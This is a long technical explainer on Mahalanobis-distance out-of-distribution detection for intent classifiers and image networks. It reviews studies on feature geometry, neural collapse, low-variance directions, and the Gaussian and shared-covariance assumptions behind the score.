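If the developers loosen the threshold slightly to keep 95% of the known requests, the detector still catches 92.7% of the OOD ones. In the example, it would wrongly reject 490 known requests instead of 666 and miss about five more OOD ones. Nearly three quarters of the rejected requests would still be for something the assistant can do, so a clarifying question is probably better than a refusal.

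### How the class means are arranged

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute their results to the geometry of the fine-tuned features. They measured the cosine of the angle between class means. For RoBERTa on CLINC150, the average was 0, so the class means are nearly perpendicular. For the CNN, it was 0.35, or an angle of about 70 degrees.

RoBERTa's class means are also almost equal in length, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the average, compared with 6% for the CNN. Requests are close in direction to the mean of their own intent, with an average cosine of 0.96, or about 16 degrees.

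Fine-tuning moves the classes apart in feature space. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured the angles between RoBERTa features before and after fine-tuning on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic. Before fine-tuning, the class means were on average 1.5 degrees apart and the posts were 4.3 degrees from their own class mean, so the topics overlapped almost completely. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the class means were 91 degrees apart and the posts were 19.6 degrees from their own class mean.

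Fine-tuning widened the clusters, measured by angle, but moved them so far apart that they stopped overlapping. This is expected from the cross-entropy loss, because the correct logit can rise above the others more easily when features from different classes point in different directions.

### Neural collapse

One theory of where this process ends is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training image classifiers after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly. The features of each class shrank towards the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. In the final state, the softmax weights also line up with the centred class means, and the classifier picks the class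 with the nearest mean.

The theory predicts a specific cosine. Let $u_k$ be the mean of class $k$ after subtraction of the average of all $K$ class means. These centred means add up to zero. If they all have length $R$ and every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k u_k\Big\|^2 = K R^2 + K(K-1)R^2 c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

No set of $K$ vectors can have a lower average cosine than this. The table compares the prediction with the measurements of Podolskiy and colleagues, which are means and standard deviations over pairs of intents. The SNIPS figures come from a single split with five known intents.

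| Dataset | Known intents | Predicted cosine | RoBERTa | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | −0.007 | 0 ± 0.08 | 0.35 ± 0.11 |
| ROSTD | 12 | −0.09 | −0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.24 ± 0.09 |
| SNIPS | 5 | −0.25 | −0.16 ± 0.12 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |

RoBERTa's cosines become more negative as the number of intents falls, as the theory predicts, but they are less negative than predicted. They also vary a lot from pair to pair, whereas under full collapse they would all be equal. CLINC150 is the weakest test of the three because the predicted cosine for 150 classes is almost 0, and 150 random directions in 768 dimensions would also average about 0. SNIPS is more informative because five random directions would hardly ever average −0.16.

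There is a catch in this comparison. The prediction is for centred means, and Podolskiy and colleagues do not mention any centring. Suppose the class means are fully collapsed except for a common part, the same vector added to each, which accounts for a share $s$ of their squared length. The average cosine is then

$$s - \frac{1-s}{K-1}$$

A common part of only 7% would change the predicted cosine on SNIPS from −0.25 to the measured −0.16. For the CNN on CLINC150, a common part of about 35% would produce the measured 0.35. CNN features often cannot be negative, which would make a common part unavoidable. The CNN may therefore be closer to neural collapse than its raw cosines suggest.

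A part common to all feature vectors has no effect on the Mahalanobis score, because the score uses only the differences $h - \mu_k$, in which that part cancels. The contrast between 0 and 0.35 therefore can't by itself explain why RoBERTa is the better encoder for this detector.

The pattern was the same on SNIPS. The CNN's features for known requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with their own class mean, against 0.98 for RoBERTa, and the angles between its class means were much more even. Yet the Mahalanobis score reached only 87.1% with the CNN, compared with 97.6% with RoBERTa. Tight, evenly spaced clusters of known requests are evidently not enough, because detection also depends on where the OOD requests fall, which none of these statistics measure.

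The shape of the clusters matters too. In the same experiments, Euclidean distance did far worse than Mahalanobis distance. If the clusters were equally wide in every direction, the two distances would rank all requests identically.

### Whether tighter clusters help

If fine-tuning helps by forming clusters, whether tighter clusters help more depends on how the OOD inputs move. If further training halves every deviation of an ID feature vector from its class mean, the covariance matrix shrinks to a quarter of its previous value and the Mahalanobis scores of ID inputs stay the same. An OOD input that has not moved now scores four times as high. But if the same training also halves the OOD input's distance to the nearest class mean, its score stays the same and detection does not improve.

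The recent evidence comes from image models. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) found that ID images tend to lie near one class mean and far from all the others, as neural collapse implies, while OOD images have more even distances to the various classes. They therefore modified a Mahalanobis score on features scaled to length one, lowering the OOD score of inputs whose distances vary strongly between classes. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, this raised the average AUROC over three image networks from 87.75% to 88.64%.

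The gain was smallest in the one image network, of three, where neural collapse cannot fully occur. Arranging $K$ class means at equal, maximal angles takes at least $K-1$ dimensions, and this network had only 768 features for its 1,000 classes. Its AUROC rose by 0.30 points, compared with about 1.2 for each of the other two. BERT-base has enough dimensions for 150 intents, so the variance term might help there as well, but Kim and Yoon tested only images. They also tuned the term's weight on OOD examples, which an assistant's developer may not have.

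Ray found, again with images, that tighter clusters can worsen OOD detection. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which penalises the distance between each feature vector and its class mean. Centre loss roughly tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class spread, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%. But the average AUROC for OOD detection fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray suggests that over-tight clusters leave too little room between the classes and make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably.

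I would not put much weight on a difference of 1.17 points here.

The result comes from one training run per version, and the average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48% over five runs with centre loss. The scores came from a small extra network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals and whose training data included OOD examples, so the result is not a direct test of the distance.

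Other work on image models disagrees about whether neural collapse helps OOD detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that it helps by separating the classes, though it may make the features less varied. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that nearly collapsed features make OOD inputs harder to separate. Both cite experiments by Haas and colleagues. Ray also cites Haas and colleagues, for the finding that scaling features to length one brings on neural collapse early and improves detection. That finding better fits the view that collapse helps. For text, the question is open, though Podolskiy and colleagues warn that a classifier that overfits its training requests could spoil the geometry the score relies on.

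### The case against fine-tuning

The main objection to fine-tuning comes from Uppaal and colleagues, who asked whether detection requires it. They computed the Mahalanobis score on pre-trained RoBERTa, using the class labels only for the means and the covariance, then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs and computed the score again. The table shows some of their AUROC results with the usual cross-entropy loss, in percent.

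| ID texts | OOD texts | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150's out-of-scope requests | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from news and Wikipedia | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Long film reviews | Short film-review excerpts | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | 55.0 | 87.7 |

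When the OOD texts came from a different dataset, the original RoBERTa detected them almost perfectly, and fine-tuning made detection worse. More training tended to reduce accuracy further. With the news and Wikipedia sentences as OOD texts, the AUROC fell from 96.1% after one epoch to 94.5% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. Two other training objectives, one of which explicitly pulls texts of the same class together, did not prevent the decline.

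Their explanation is that pre-training already groups texts by source and style. Newsgroup posts all lie in one narrow region, away from film reviews and voice commands. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup region into a separate cluster for each topic. The network also maps an unfamiliar text towards the topics it most resembles, so the text may end up between two clusters instead of far from all of them.

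Some of these tests are easy, however. Newsgroup posts are much longer than requests to an assistant, so a detector that only counted words might do well. Length may also explain why long film reviews were the hardest OOD texts for the original RoBERTa to tell from newsgroup posts. The drop from 99.6% to 89.3% is not clearly a loss, because both sets contain positive and negative film reviews and the classifier's labels still apply to the OOD texts. A system that flagged nearly all of them would reject inputs it could have handled.

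The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. Here Uppaal and colleagues divided the categories of one news collection into known and unknown ones, keeping similar categories such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side. The original RoBERTa was little better than chance, at 55.0%, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 87.7%. The nearest-neighbour score improved as well. (The published table has identical figures for cross-entropy and one of the other objectives in this row, so one may be a copying error. A second measurement with cross-entropy, one layer later, gave a similar 88.7%.)

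The change in angles explains the improvement. Before fine-tuning, the unknown articles lay on average only 0.1 degrees further from the nearest class mean than the known ones did. After one epoch, the difference was 12 degrees. Because all the articles share a source and a style, pre-trained features do little to separate known from unknown articles. During fine-tuning, the encoder learns from the labels which differences in content matter.

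### Why CLINC150 behaves like the news categories

Crowd workers wrote both the known and the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, so the two also share a source and a style. An encoder that groups texts by source and style will put them all in the same region of feature space.

The original RoBERTa perfectly distinguishes the out-of-scope requests from newsgroup posts. But when the requests had to be distinguished from those in CLINC150's own 150 intents, the best detector that Xu, Ren and colleagues built on the original RoBERTa, using Mahalanobis distances from all 12 layers, reached only 78.6%. Podolskiy and colleagues measured 98.4% with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the intents. Fine-tuning is not the only difference between the two detectors, because the first also used no intent labels. However, Podolskiy and colleagues also plotted the terms of the Mahalanobis distance for RoBERTa with and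 without fine-tuning, and the terms differed clearly between known and out-of-scope requests only with fine-tuning.

A bank's assistant mostly faces this second kind of problem, since its users rarely send it newsgroup posts. If it also has to catch pasted emails or other foreign material, the developers could keep the original encoder as a second detector, though they would then have to run two encoders. The original cannot replace the fine-tuned one because it does not sort requests well. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a new top layer on the newsgroup topics and left the encoder unchanged, accuracy was about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after 10 epochs of full fine-tuning.

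### Recent detectors that leave the encoder unchanged

Two recent intent detectors nevertheless work without fine-tuning an encoder on the intents. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines two frozen sentence encoders and trains a small network on top of them. The training data include unrelated questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and artificial OOD examples made by mixing the features of two different intents. The detector then rejects requests with a low top probability, as MSP does, but with better training.

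On CLINC150, it reached an F1 of 95.9 on unknown requests, averaged over settings with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known. A Mahalanobis baseline scored 66.2, but this was the multi-layer detector of Xu, Ren and colleagues, which ignores the intent labels, not the one Podolskiy and colleagues tested. Most of the unknown requests also came from held-out intents, so the results are weak evidence of which of the two would win on the usual CLINC150 test.

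F1 is also hard to interpret here because it depends on the share of unknown requests. With a quarter of the intents known, 80% of the test requests are unknown, and a detector that rejected everything would score 88.9. The Mahalanobis baseline scored 84.9 in that setting and DROID 98.6.

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) stays closer to the Mahalanobis score. It uses MiniLM, a small encoder built for comparing sentences, without further training. It splits each intent into two clusters, since people can phrase the same request in different ways, and gives each cluster its own variances but no covariances between features. A request is OOD if it lies outside every cluster's boundary. The method achieved the best F1 on unknown requests on CLINC150 and two other datasets, but the seven competing methods did not include the Mahalanobis score on a fine-tuned encoder.

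These results are consistent with the original RoBERTa doing badly on CLINC150, because MiniLM's earlier training had already taught it to place sentences by meaning, which RoBERTa's pre-training does not do directly. The first system adapts one of its encoders to unlabelled requests and uses the intent labels to train the layers above. On a set of banking requests with half the intents known, Rashwan and colleagues measured an F1 on unknown requests of 92.9 with an encoder adapted to CLINC150's text, compared with 78.8 with a generic one. The features have to reflect what the user is asking for, and fine-tuning on intent labels is one way to achieve that.

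## Which directions carry the signal

The CNN's results on SNIPS showed that tight clusters of known requests do not guarantee good detection. Detection also depends on whether unfamiliar requests differ from the known ones in directions where the known ones hardly vary. We can check this by splitting the Mahalanobis score into one term per direction.

### One term for each direction

The score is a sum with one term for each eigen-direction of the shared covariance: the squared deviation along that direction divided by the variance $\lambda_j$ along it. In the two-dimensional example, point B's entire score of 25 comes from the second feature. The same shift of 0.5 along the first feature would add only 0.25, because the first feature's variance is 100 times larger.

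Each term averages exactly 1 over the training requests, because $\lambda_j$ is the average squared deviation in direction $j$. A direction therefore helps to separate out-of-distribution (OOD) requests if their term in that direction averages well above 1, and low variance alone does not ensure this.

The number of directions matters too, because a weak signal in hundreds of them can outweigh a strong signal in a few. Suppose a network has 512 features, the terms of the squared distance are independent, and the known inputs follow the Gaussian model, so that each of their terms has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. If the terms of OOD inputs average 3 in nine of the directions, their sum over those nine is 18 higher than for known inputs, or 4.2 standard deviations. If they average only 1.5 in the other 503 directions, the sum over those is about 252 higher, or 7.9 standard deviations.

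Euclidean distance omits the division by $\lambda_j$, so the high-variance directions dominate it and a faint signal in the others is lost.

The score can also be split along directions other than the eigen-directions. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that any set of vectors $w_j$ with $\sum_j w_j w_j^\top = \Sigma^{-1}$ gives the same total. The eigen-directions are convenient because they are perpendicular and can be ordered from highest variance to lowest, so researchers can drop those at one end and test how well the rest detect OOD inputs.

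### Nine components and the other 503

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) applies this approach to image classifiers. A softmax layer compares classes through weighted sums of the features, so the features of each class tend to stretch outwards from the origin in their own direction. Classes that stretch in different directions cannot share a covariance matrix, and in a digit classifier restricted to two features, the shared Gaussian shape visibly failed to fit them. Yet the score worked very well on ordinary networks, which have hundreds of features. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that it relies on directions that play little part in classification.

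In a network with 512 features, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a simple classifier that used all 512 principal components of the features was 94.1% accurate. It was equally accurate with only the nine components with the highest variance. With only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

For OOD detection, the result was almost the reverse. Kamoi and Kobayashi computed what they call a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums the terms of only some components, using SVHN house numbers as the OOD images.

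| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 components | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, components 10–512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis, components 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Euclidean distance | 89.33% |

The 503 components that are nearly useless for classification detect the house numbers as well as the full score does. The first nine alone reach 88.09% with less than 2% of the dimensions, but adding them to the other 503 does not improve detection.

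The cut-off of nine is a natural choice for ten classes, although Kamoi and Kobayashi call it arbitrary. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and for $K$ classes the differences between weight vectors span at most $K-1$ directions. Here, that leaves 503 directions in which a feature vector can move without changing any probability. These may not be exactly the last 503 principal components, but the accuracy figures suggest that they are close.

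The accuracy test used components of the raw features, while the table used components of the features after subtracting the class means, so the two sets of nine may differ. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi also ran the detection test on components of the raw features, ignoring the class labels. Components 10–512 reached 93.94% in that test, so the conclusion holds.

### Evidence from other images

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, found much the same in a different task, detecting defects in photographs of manufactured objects and materials. They used a network trained on ImageNet, with no further training, and fitted one Gaussian per type of object or material to the features of its defect-free images. The table shows the AUROC for one 272-feature stage of the network.

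| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 96.7% |
| Highest-variance ones, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Highest-variance ones, holding 95% | 87.1% |
| Lowest-variance ones, holding 1% | 96.1% |
| Lowest-variance ones, holding 0.01% (about 16 components) | 89.6% |

Components that together hold 1% of the variance do almost as well as all 272. Discarding low-variance components, a common way to compress data, removes much of the signal here.

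Low-variance directions also made thresholds set from theory less accurate. Rippel and colleagues used the chi-squared distribution to set a threshold for a 4.6% false-alarm rate with a smaller network. The actual rate was 19.3% with all directions, 29.8% with only the low-variance ones, and 10.1% with only the high-variance ones.

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct the feature vectors of known medical images. Along each direction, they divided the average squared reconstruction error for OOD images by that for known images. This ratio was on average 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. Because the study measured reconstruction errors rather than distances to class means, it is stronger evidence that low-variance directions carry the signal in general than that they do so for Mahalanobis distance.

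### Dropping the labels

If most of the signal lies in directions that do not separate the classes, the detector should hardly need class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It uses a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$(h - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h - \mu_0)$$

On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the marginal distance and the original score both had an AUROC of 93.92%. A second comparison used the multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues, with its altered input images, on 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The two scores never differed by more than 0.8 points when the detector was tuned on the same kind of OOD images as in the test.

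The two-dimensional example shows why the two distances can agree and when they differ. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the variances around it are 17 and 0.01. Each cell below gives the first feature's term plus the second's.

| New request | Mahalanobis score | Marginal distance |
|---|---|---|
| A (5, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| B (4, 0.5) | 0 + 25 = 25 | 0.9 + 25 = 25.9 |
| C (0, 0) | 16 + 0 = 16 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

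Both intents have a mean of 0 in the second feature, so the detector measures the same distance there from the class mean as from the overall mean. Point B gets almost the same score either way. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, most directions can be like this one.

Point C lies halfway between the intents. The Mahalanobis score flags it, but its marginal distance is 0, lower than that of any training request. The marginal distance should therefore do badly on inputs that differ from the known classes mainly in the directions that separate those classes. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of only 52.9% for the marginal distance with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. In this near-OOD test, the signal was in the high-variance directions.

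Kamoi and Kobayashi also predicted from their result that, if the Mahalanobis score and the softmax use different information, combining them should work better than using either one alone. They combined the marginal distance with ODIN, a refinement of MSP. To see how well the detector generalised, they tuned it on images of house numbers and tested it on photographs of objects. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the marginal distance reached an AUROC of 74.1%, ODIN 68.2% and the combination 86.3%. For another network trained on the same images, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%. The combination helped in most of their tests, which fits the prediction, but the improvement was not reliable.

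### The same pattern in intents

Podolskiy and colleagues carried out a similar analysis on CLINC150. They computed every term of the distance for every test request and plotted the terms in order of decreasing variance, with a dividing line at the 150th component because the dataset has 150 intents. For the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the OOD requests had larger terms beyond the line than before it, while the known requests showed no such change. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the trained CNN. (The caption of the published plot seems to describe the difference the other way round, but the score could not work if OOD requests had the smaller terms.)

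Podolskiy and colleagues' comparison of distances gives better evidence than a plot of how well those components detect OOD requests on their own. They tested the original score, the marginal distance, partial versions that start at the 150th component, and Euclidean distance. All the Mahalanobis versions did about equally well, and Euclidean distance did far worse. So on intents, too, the detector loses little without the labels or without the highest-variance components.

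They did not run the reverse test, which would use only the first 149 components. Those components might also detect OOD requests fairly well, as the first nine did for images.

The poor result for Euclidean distance contrasts with the result for the BiLSTM of Xu, He and colleagues, where the covariance matrix added almost nothing on CLINC150. How much the matrix helps evidently depends on how the encoder spreads its features. The marginal distance also held up better when Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the training data. It needs only one mean, estimated from all the requests, instead of 150 means estimated from at most 100 requests each.

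Talur and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained RoBERTa on 60 requests, five for each ROSTD intent. The AUROC was 85.0% when they computed the covariance matrix from those 60 requests and 98.9% when they computed it from about 30,000, although the encoder's training was the same. Sixty requests vary along at most 59 directions, so the matrix computed from them contains no information about the other 709.

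### How known requests leave room for unknown ones

The best explanation for these results is that fine-tuning confines the known intents to a small part of the feature space, while unfamiliar text extends into the rest. The means of 150 intents differ along at most 149 of RoBERTa's 768 directions. After fine-tuning, the features of known requests point in nearly the same direction as their class means, with an average cosine of 0.96. That leaves at most about 8% of their squared length for the 600 or so directions outside the span of the means. The variances in those directions are small, so even a modest deviation adds a lot to the Mahalanobis distance.

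For example, the request for a pancake recipe may be close to "check balance" along the 149 directions that affect the softmax, in which case the classifier will be confident. But the features may also encode that the text is about food. If they do so in the other 619 directions, that information can change the Mahalanobis score but not the softmax output.

This account explains why the score can beat MSP using features that hardly matter for classification, why the marginal distance works on the same data, and why a shared covariance does less harm than expected. The spokes that Kamoi and Kobayashi worried about lie mostly in the directions that separate the classes, and the score also depends on other directions.

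Two steps in this account are less certain. The spread of known requests has been observed to shrink in the other 619 directions, in line with neural collapse, but the cross-entropy loss does not directly require this. Unfamiliar text is also not guaranteed to extend into those directions. It plausibly does so because training removes variation only among the requests in the training set, and leaves in place much of what the encoder learned to distinguish in pre-training.

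Rippel and colleagues found a signal in low-variance directions without fine-tuning. Their network could already represent a scratch or a dent, and products without defects did not vary in that respect. RoBERTa without fine-tuning does not have this advantage on CLINC150, where known and OOD requests share a source and a style.

### Image models that do not fit the pattern

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) ran the broadest test of the idea in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, using a range of large image models with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. For each eigen-direction, they measured the gap between the average term for OOD images and the average term for known images. They then recomputed the detector's error rate using only the highest-variance directions, adding more step by step, and repeated this starting from the lowest-variance directions.

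The most useful directions varied by model. Some models came close to their best error rate with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer, trained on a larger version of ImageNet and not fine-tuned on the 1,000 known classes, performed best using mainly the low-variance directions.

A large gap between the averages did not ensure few errors either. One version of the model BEiTv2 had larger gaps in many directions than another version but detected OOD images no better. Errors depend on how much the scores of individual inputs overlap, and averages do not show that. Janiak and colleagues trace part of the overlap to the way each input's deviation is spread over the directions. If $p_j$ is the share of the squared deviation that lies along direction $j$, then

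$$(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k) = \|h-\mu_k\|^2 \sum_j \frac{p_j}{\lambda_j}$$

In the two-dimensional example, a deviation of length 0.5 along the first feature scores 0.25. If a tenth of its squared length moves to the second feature, the score rises to 2.7, although the point is no further from the mean. Known inputs also differ in how much of their deviation lies along low-variance features. Dividing by small variances amplifies these differences as well as the signal, so the scores of known inputs can vary widely and overlap with those of OOD inputs.

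These results may not carry over fully to intent classifiers. The base-sized models in the study have 768 features for 1,000 classes, so the class means can differ in every direction. With 150 intents and the same number of features, the class means are identical in at least 619 directions. No comparable study covers a range of text encoders, and the component analysis of intents uses only one dataset and one fine-tuned transformer.

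An unfamiliar input can also deviate along a direction in which the known inputs already vary a lot. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found this when they tested a skin-lesion classifier on photographs with ink marks. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like the reddish lesions. The colour differences lay along high-variance directions, where the score divides them by a large number. When Anthony and colleagues removed those directions from the features, the performance gap between the ink colours shrank for several detectors of this kind.

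For intents, the equivalent would be a request that differs from the known requests in the same ways they differ from each other. If only the phrasing differs, the low score is desirable because the assistant should still answer. But if the request is for an unsupported action, the detector will miss it.

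## Whether the features are Gaussian with one shared covariance

The model behind the Mahalanobis score assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Either assumption can fail alone, since the clusters could be Gaussian but differ in width, or they could all have the same non-Gaussian shape. Most of the tests come from image models, where both assumptions often fail. How much this matters depends on which one fails and how.

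### What the ranking needs

Ranking requests by their distance to one class does not require a Gaussian. Write $d_k$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $k$, and suppose that the density of the class depends only on this distance:

$$p(h \mid k) = c \, f(d_k)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $f$ can be any decreasing function. The Gaussian has $f(d) = e^{-d/2}$. For 768 features, the multivariate Student distribution has $f(d) = (1 + d/\nu)^{-(\nu + 768)/2}$ and produces extreme values far more often, especially when $\nu$ is small. Such distributions are called elliptical because points of equal density form ellipsoids. In all of them, density falls as distance grows, so ranking the points of one class by density gives the same order whichever $f$ is used. If all classes share $f$ and $\Sigma$, the class nearest to a point also has the highest density there.

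Heavy tails can still make detection worse, because the scores of known and OOD requests can overlap even when distance orders requests correctly by density. Suppose that half the known requests are 20% closer to their class mean than they would be under a Gaussian, and the other half are 20% farther away. Density still falls with distance, but the scores, which must average 768, now cluster around 473 and 1,063. An OOD request with a score of 900 would be more than three standard deviations above the average under a Gaussian model, but here it scores lower than about half of the known requests.

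Differences in spread between classes do more damage because they change how requests rank. In the two-dimensional example, both intents had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the second feature. Suppose the standard deviations are instead 0.02 for "transfer money" and 0.14 for "check balance". The pooled variance is still (0.0004 + 0.0196)/2 = 0.01, so the shared covariance does not change. A request 0.1 from the "transfer money" mean in this feature is now five standard deviations away, yet it scores only 1. An ordinary balance request, two standard deviations from its own mean, scores 7.8. With the threshold of about 6 from the earlier example, the detector accepts the strange request and rejects the ordinary one, and no other threshold would make it do the reverse.

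### Feature lengths in image models

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both assumptions on image networks trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to explain why the score works better on some networks than others. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the known images, the score accepted 58.2% of the OOD images in the NINCO test set when it used features from SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy. It accepted only 31.3% with features from a vision transformer trained with a recipe called "augreg", although that network was less accurate, at 84.5%.

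Their first test uses the length of the feature vectors. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$, and its covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, then its squared length has the following mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j, \qquad \text{Var}\,\|h\|^2 = \sum_j \left(2\lambda_j^2 + 4 m_j^2 \lambda_j\right)$$

where $m_j$ is the coordinate of $\mu$ along the $j$-th eigen-direction. With many features, the random contributions largely average out. For example, if 768 features each have a variance of 1 and the class mean has a squared length of 768, the squared length of a feature vector averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of about 68. The length itself is then about 39 and varies by only 2%.

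Gaussian features would vary more in length if a few directions held most of the variance, so Müller and Hein also drew artificial features from Gaussians with SwinV2's own class means and shared covariance. These features hardly varied in length within a class. The real features varied widely in length, both within and between classes, and some were extremely long.

Quantile plots confirmed the heavy tails. These plots compare the sorted feature values along one direction with the values expected from a Gaussian, and the points form a straight line if the two agree. The line was nearly straight for the augreg transformer, but its ends bent sharply away for SwinV2 and another transformer, DeiT3.

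To test whether the classes share one covariance, Müller and Hein rescaled the features so that the pooled variance was 1 in every direction. They then measured how far each class's variance was from 1, squared the difference, and averaged over random directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the augreg transformer. The square roots of these averages give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared one, about 51% for SwinV2 and 22% for the augreg model. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because with more than 1,000 images per class it would add only about 0.002 to either average under the Gaussian model.

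Fine-tuning alone can cause this difference. One of the other networks, "augreg2", started from the same pre-trained weights as an augreg model but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different image alterations. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its feature lengths varied strongly and it accepted 69.8% of the NINCO images.

### Why short feature vectors look familiar

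In SwinV2, images with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether or not they belonged to a known class. Müller and Hein checked that length was the cause by multiplying only the OOD feature vectors by a constant. The detector caught every OOD image when the vectors were doubled in length and accepted every one when they were cut to about half. It still accepted them all when the constant was zero, which moved every OOD vector to the origin.

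The formula shows how this can happen. The score of the origin is

$$\min_k \, \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k$$

which is the squared distance from the origin to the nearest class mean. A known input with 768 features scores about 768. If the nearest class mean is 20 standard deviations from the origin, the origin scores only 400. The detector accepts it, although no training input is anywhere near it.

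A perfectly Gaussian class would have the same weakness. Its inputs would almost never score as low as 400, which is more than nine standard deviations below the average, but the detector would accept an input with that score because it only rejects high scores. Müller and Hein attribute the link between feature vector length and score in SwinV2 to the large differences in typical length between classes. These differences plausibly make the problem worse, since classes with short vectors lie close to the origin.

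The short features came mostly from artificial images, such as plain black squares, which produce little activity in the network. This explains the odd earlier finding that the Mahalanobis score often misses the easiest OOD images. With SwinV2, the detector failed on 10 of 17 sets of artificial images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each of those 10 sets. Natural OOD images did not generally have short features, and in many of the networks, NINCO images had longer features than known images.

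### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the scores, so only the vector's direction matters. The network needs no further training. With this change, SwinV2 no longer failed on any of the 17 artificial sets.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the method reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it improved the score for 41 of the networks. Without one network, whose share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, the average reduction would still be about 6.6 points. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

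The table shows five of the networks, all pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. "Deviation" measures how much the class variances differ from the shared one, and the last two columns give the share of NINCO images accepted.

| Image network | Deviation, original | Deviation, unit length | Accepted, original | Accepted, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
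| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

Scaling lowered both the deviation and the error in the first four rows. But the deviation poorly predicts which network will do well. ConvNeXtV2, with a deviation of 0.23, did slightly better than the augreg model, with 0.05, while augreg2, with 0.14, did far worse than either. Violated assumptions are therefore only part of the explanation, and the position of the OOD images must account for much of the rest.

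Unit-length features still cannot be exactly Gaussian, but they came closer in the quantile plots because scaling removed the extreme lengths. The detector's mistakes were also spread more evenly across classes after scaling. The 5% of known images that SwinV2's detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 afterwards. Random rejections among the 50,000 test images would fall in about 920 classes, so some classes still had more than their share.

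### Predicting success from the known data

Janiak and colleagues studied image models and found that the most useful directions vary from model to model. They also looked for properties of the known features that predict how well the score works, which could help a developer judge in advance whether it suits a given encoder. The best predictor they report is the product of two numbers.

The local dimensionality $m$ measures the number of directions in which the features spread out around a typical input. If the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^m$, the local dimensionality is $m$. Janiak and colleagues estimated it from each input's 50 nearest neighbours.

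The other is the within-class spectral slope $s$, which describes how quickly the variances in the shared covariance shrink. It is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. For instance, a slope of −0.01 means that the variance falls by about 1% from each direction to the next, or more than 2,000-fold over 768 directions. When the slope is steep, an input's score depends more on which directions it deviates in, so the scores of known inputs can vary more.

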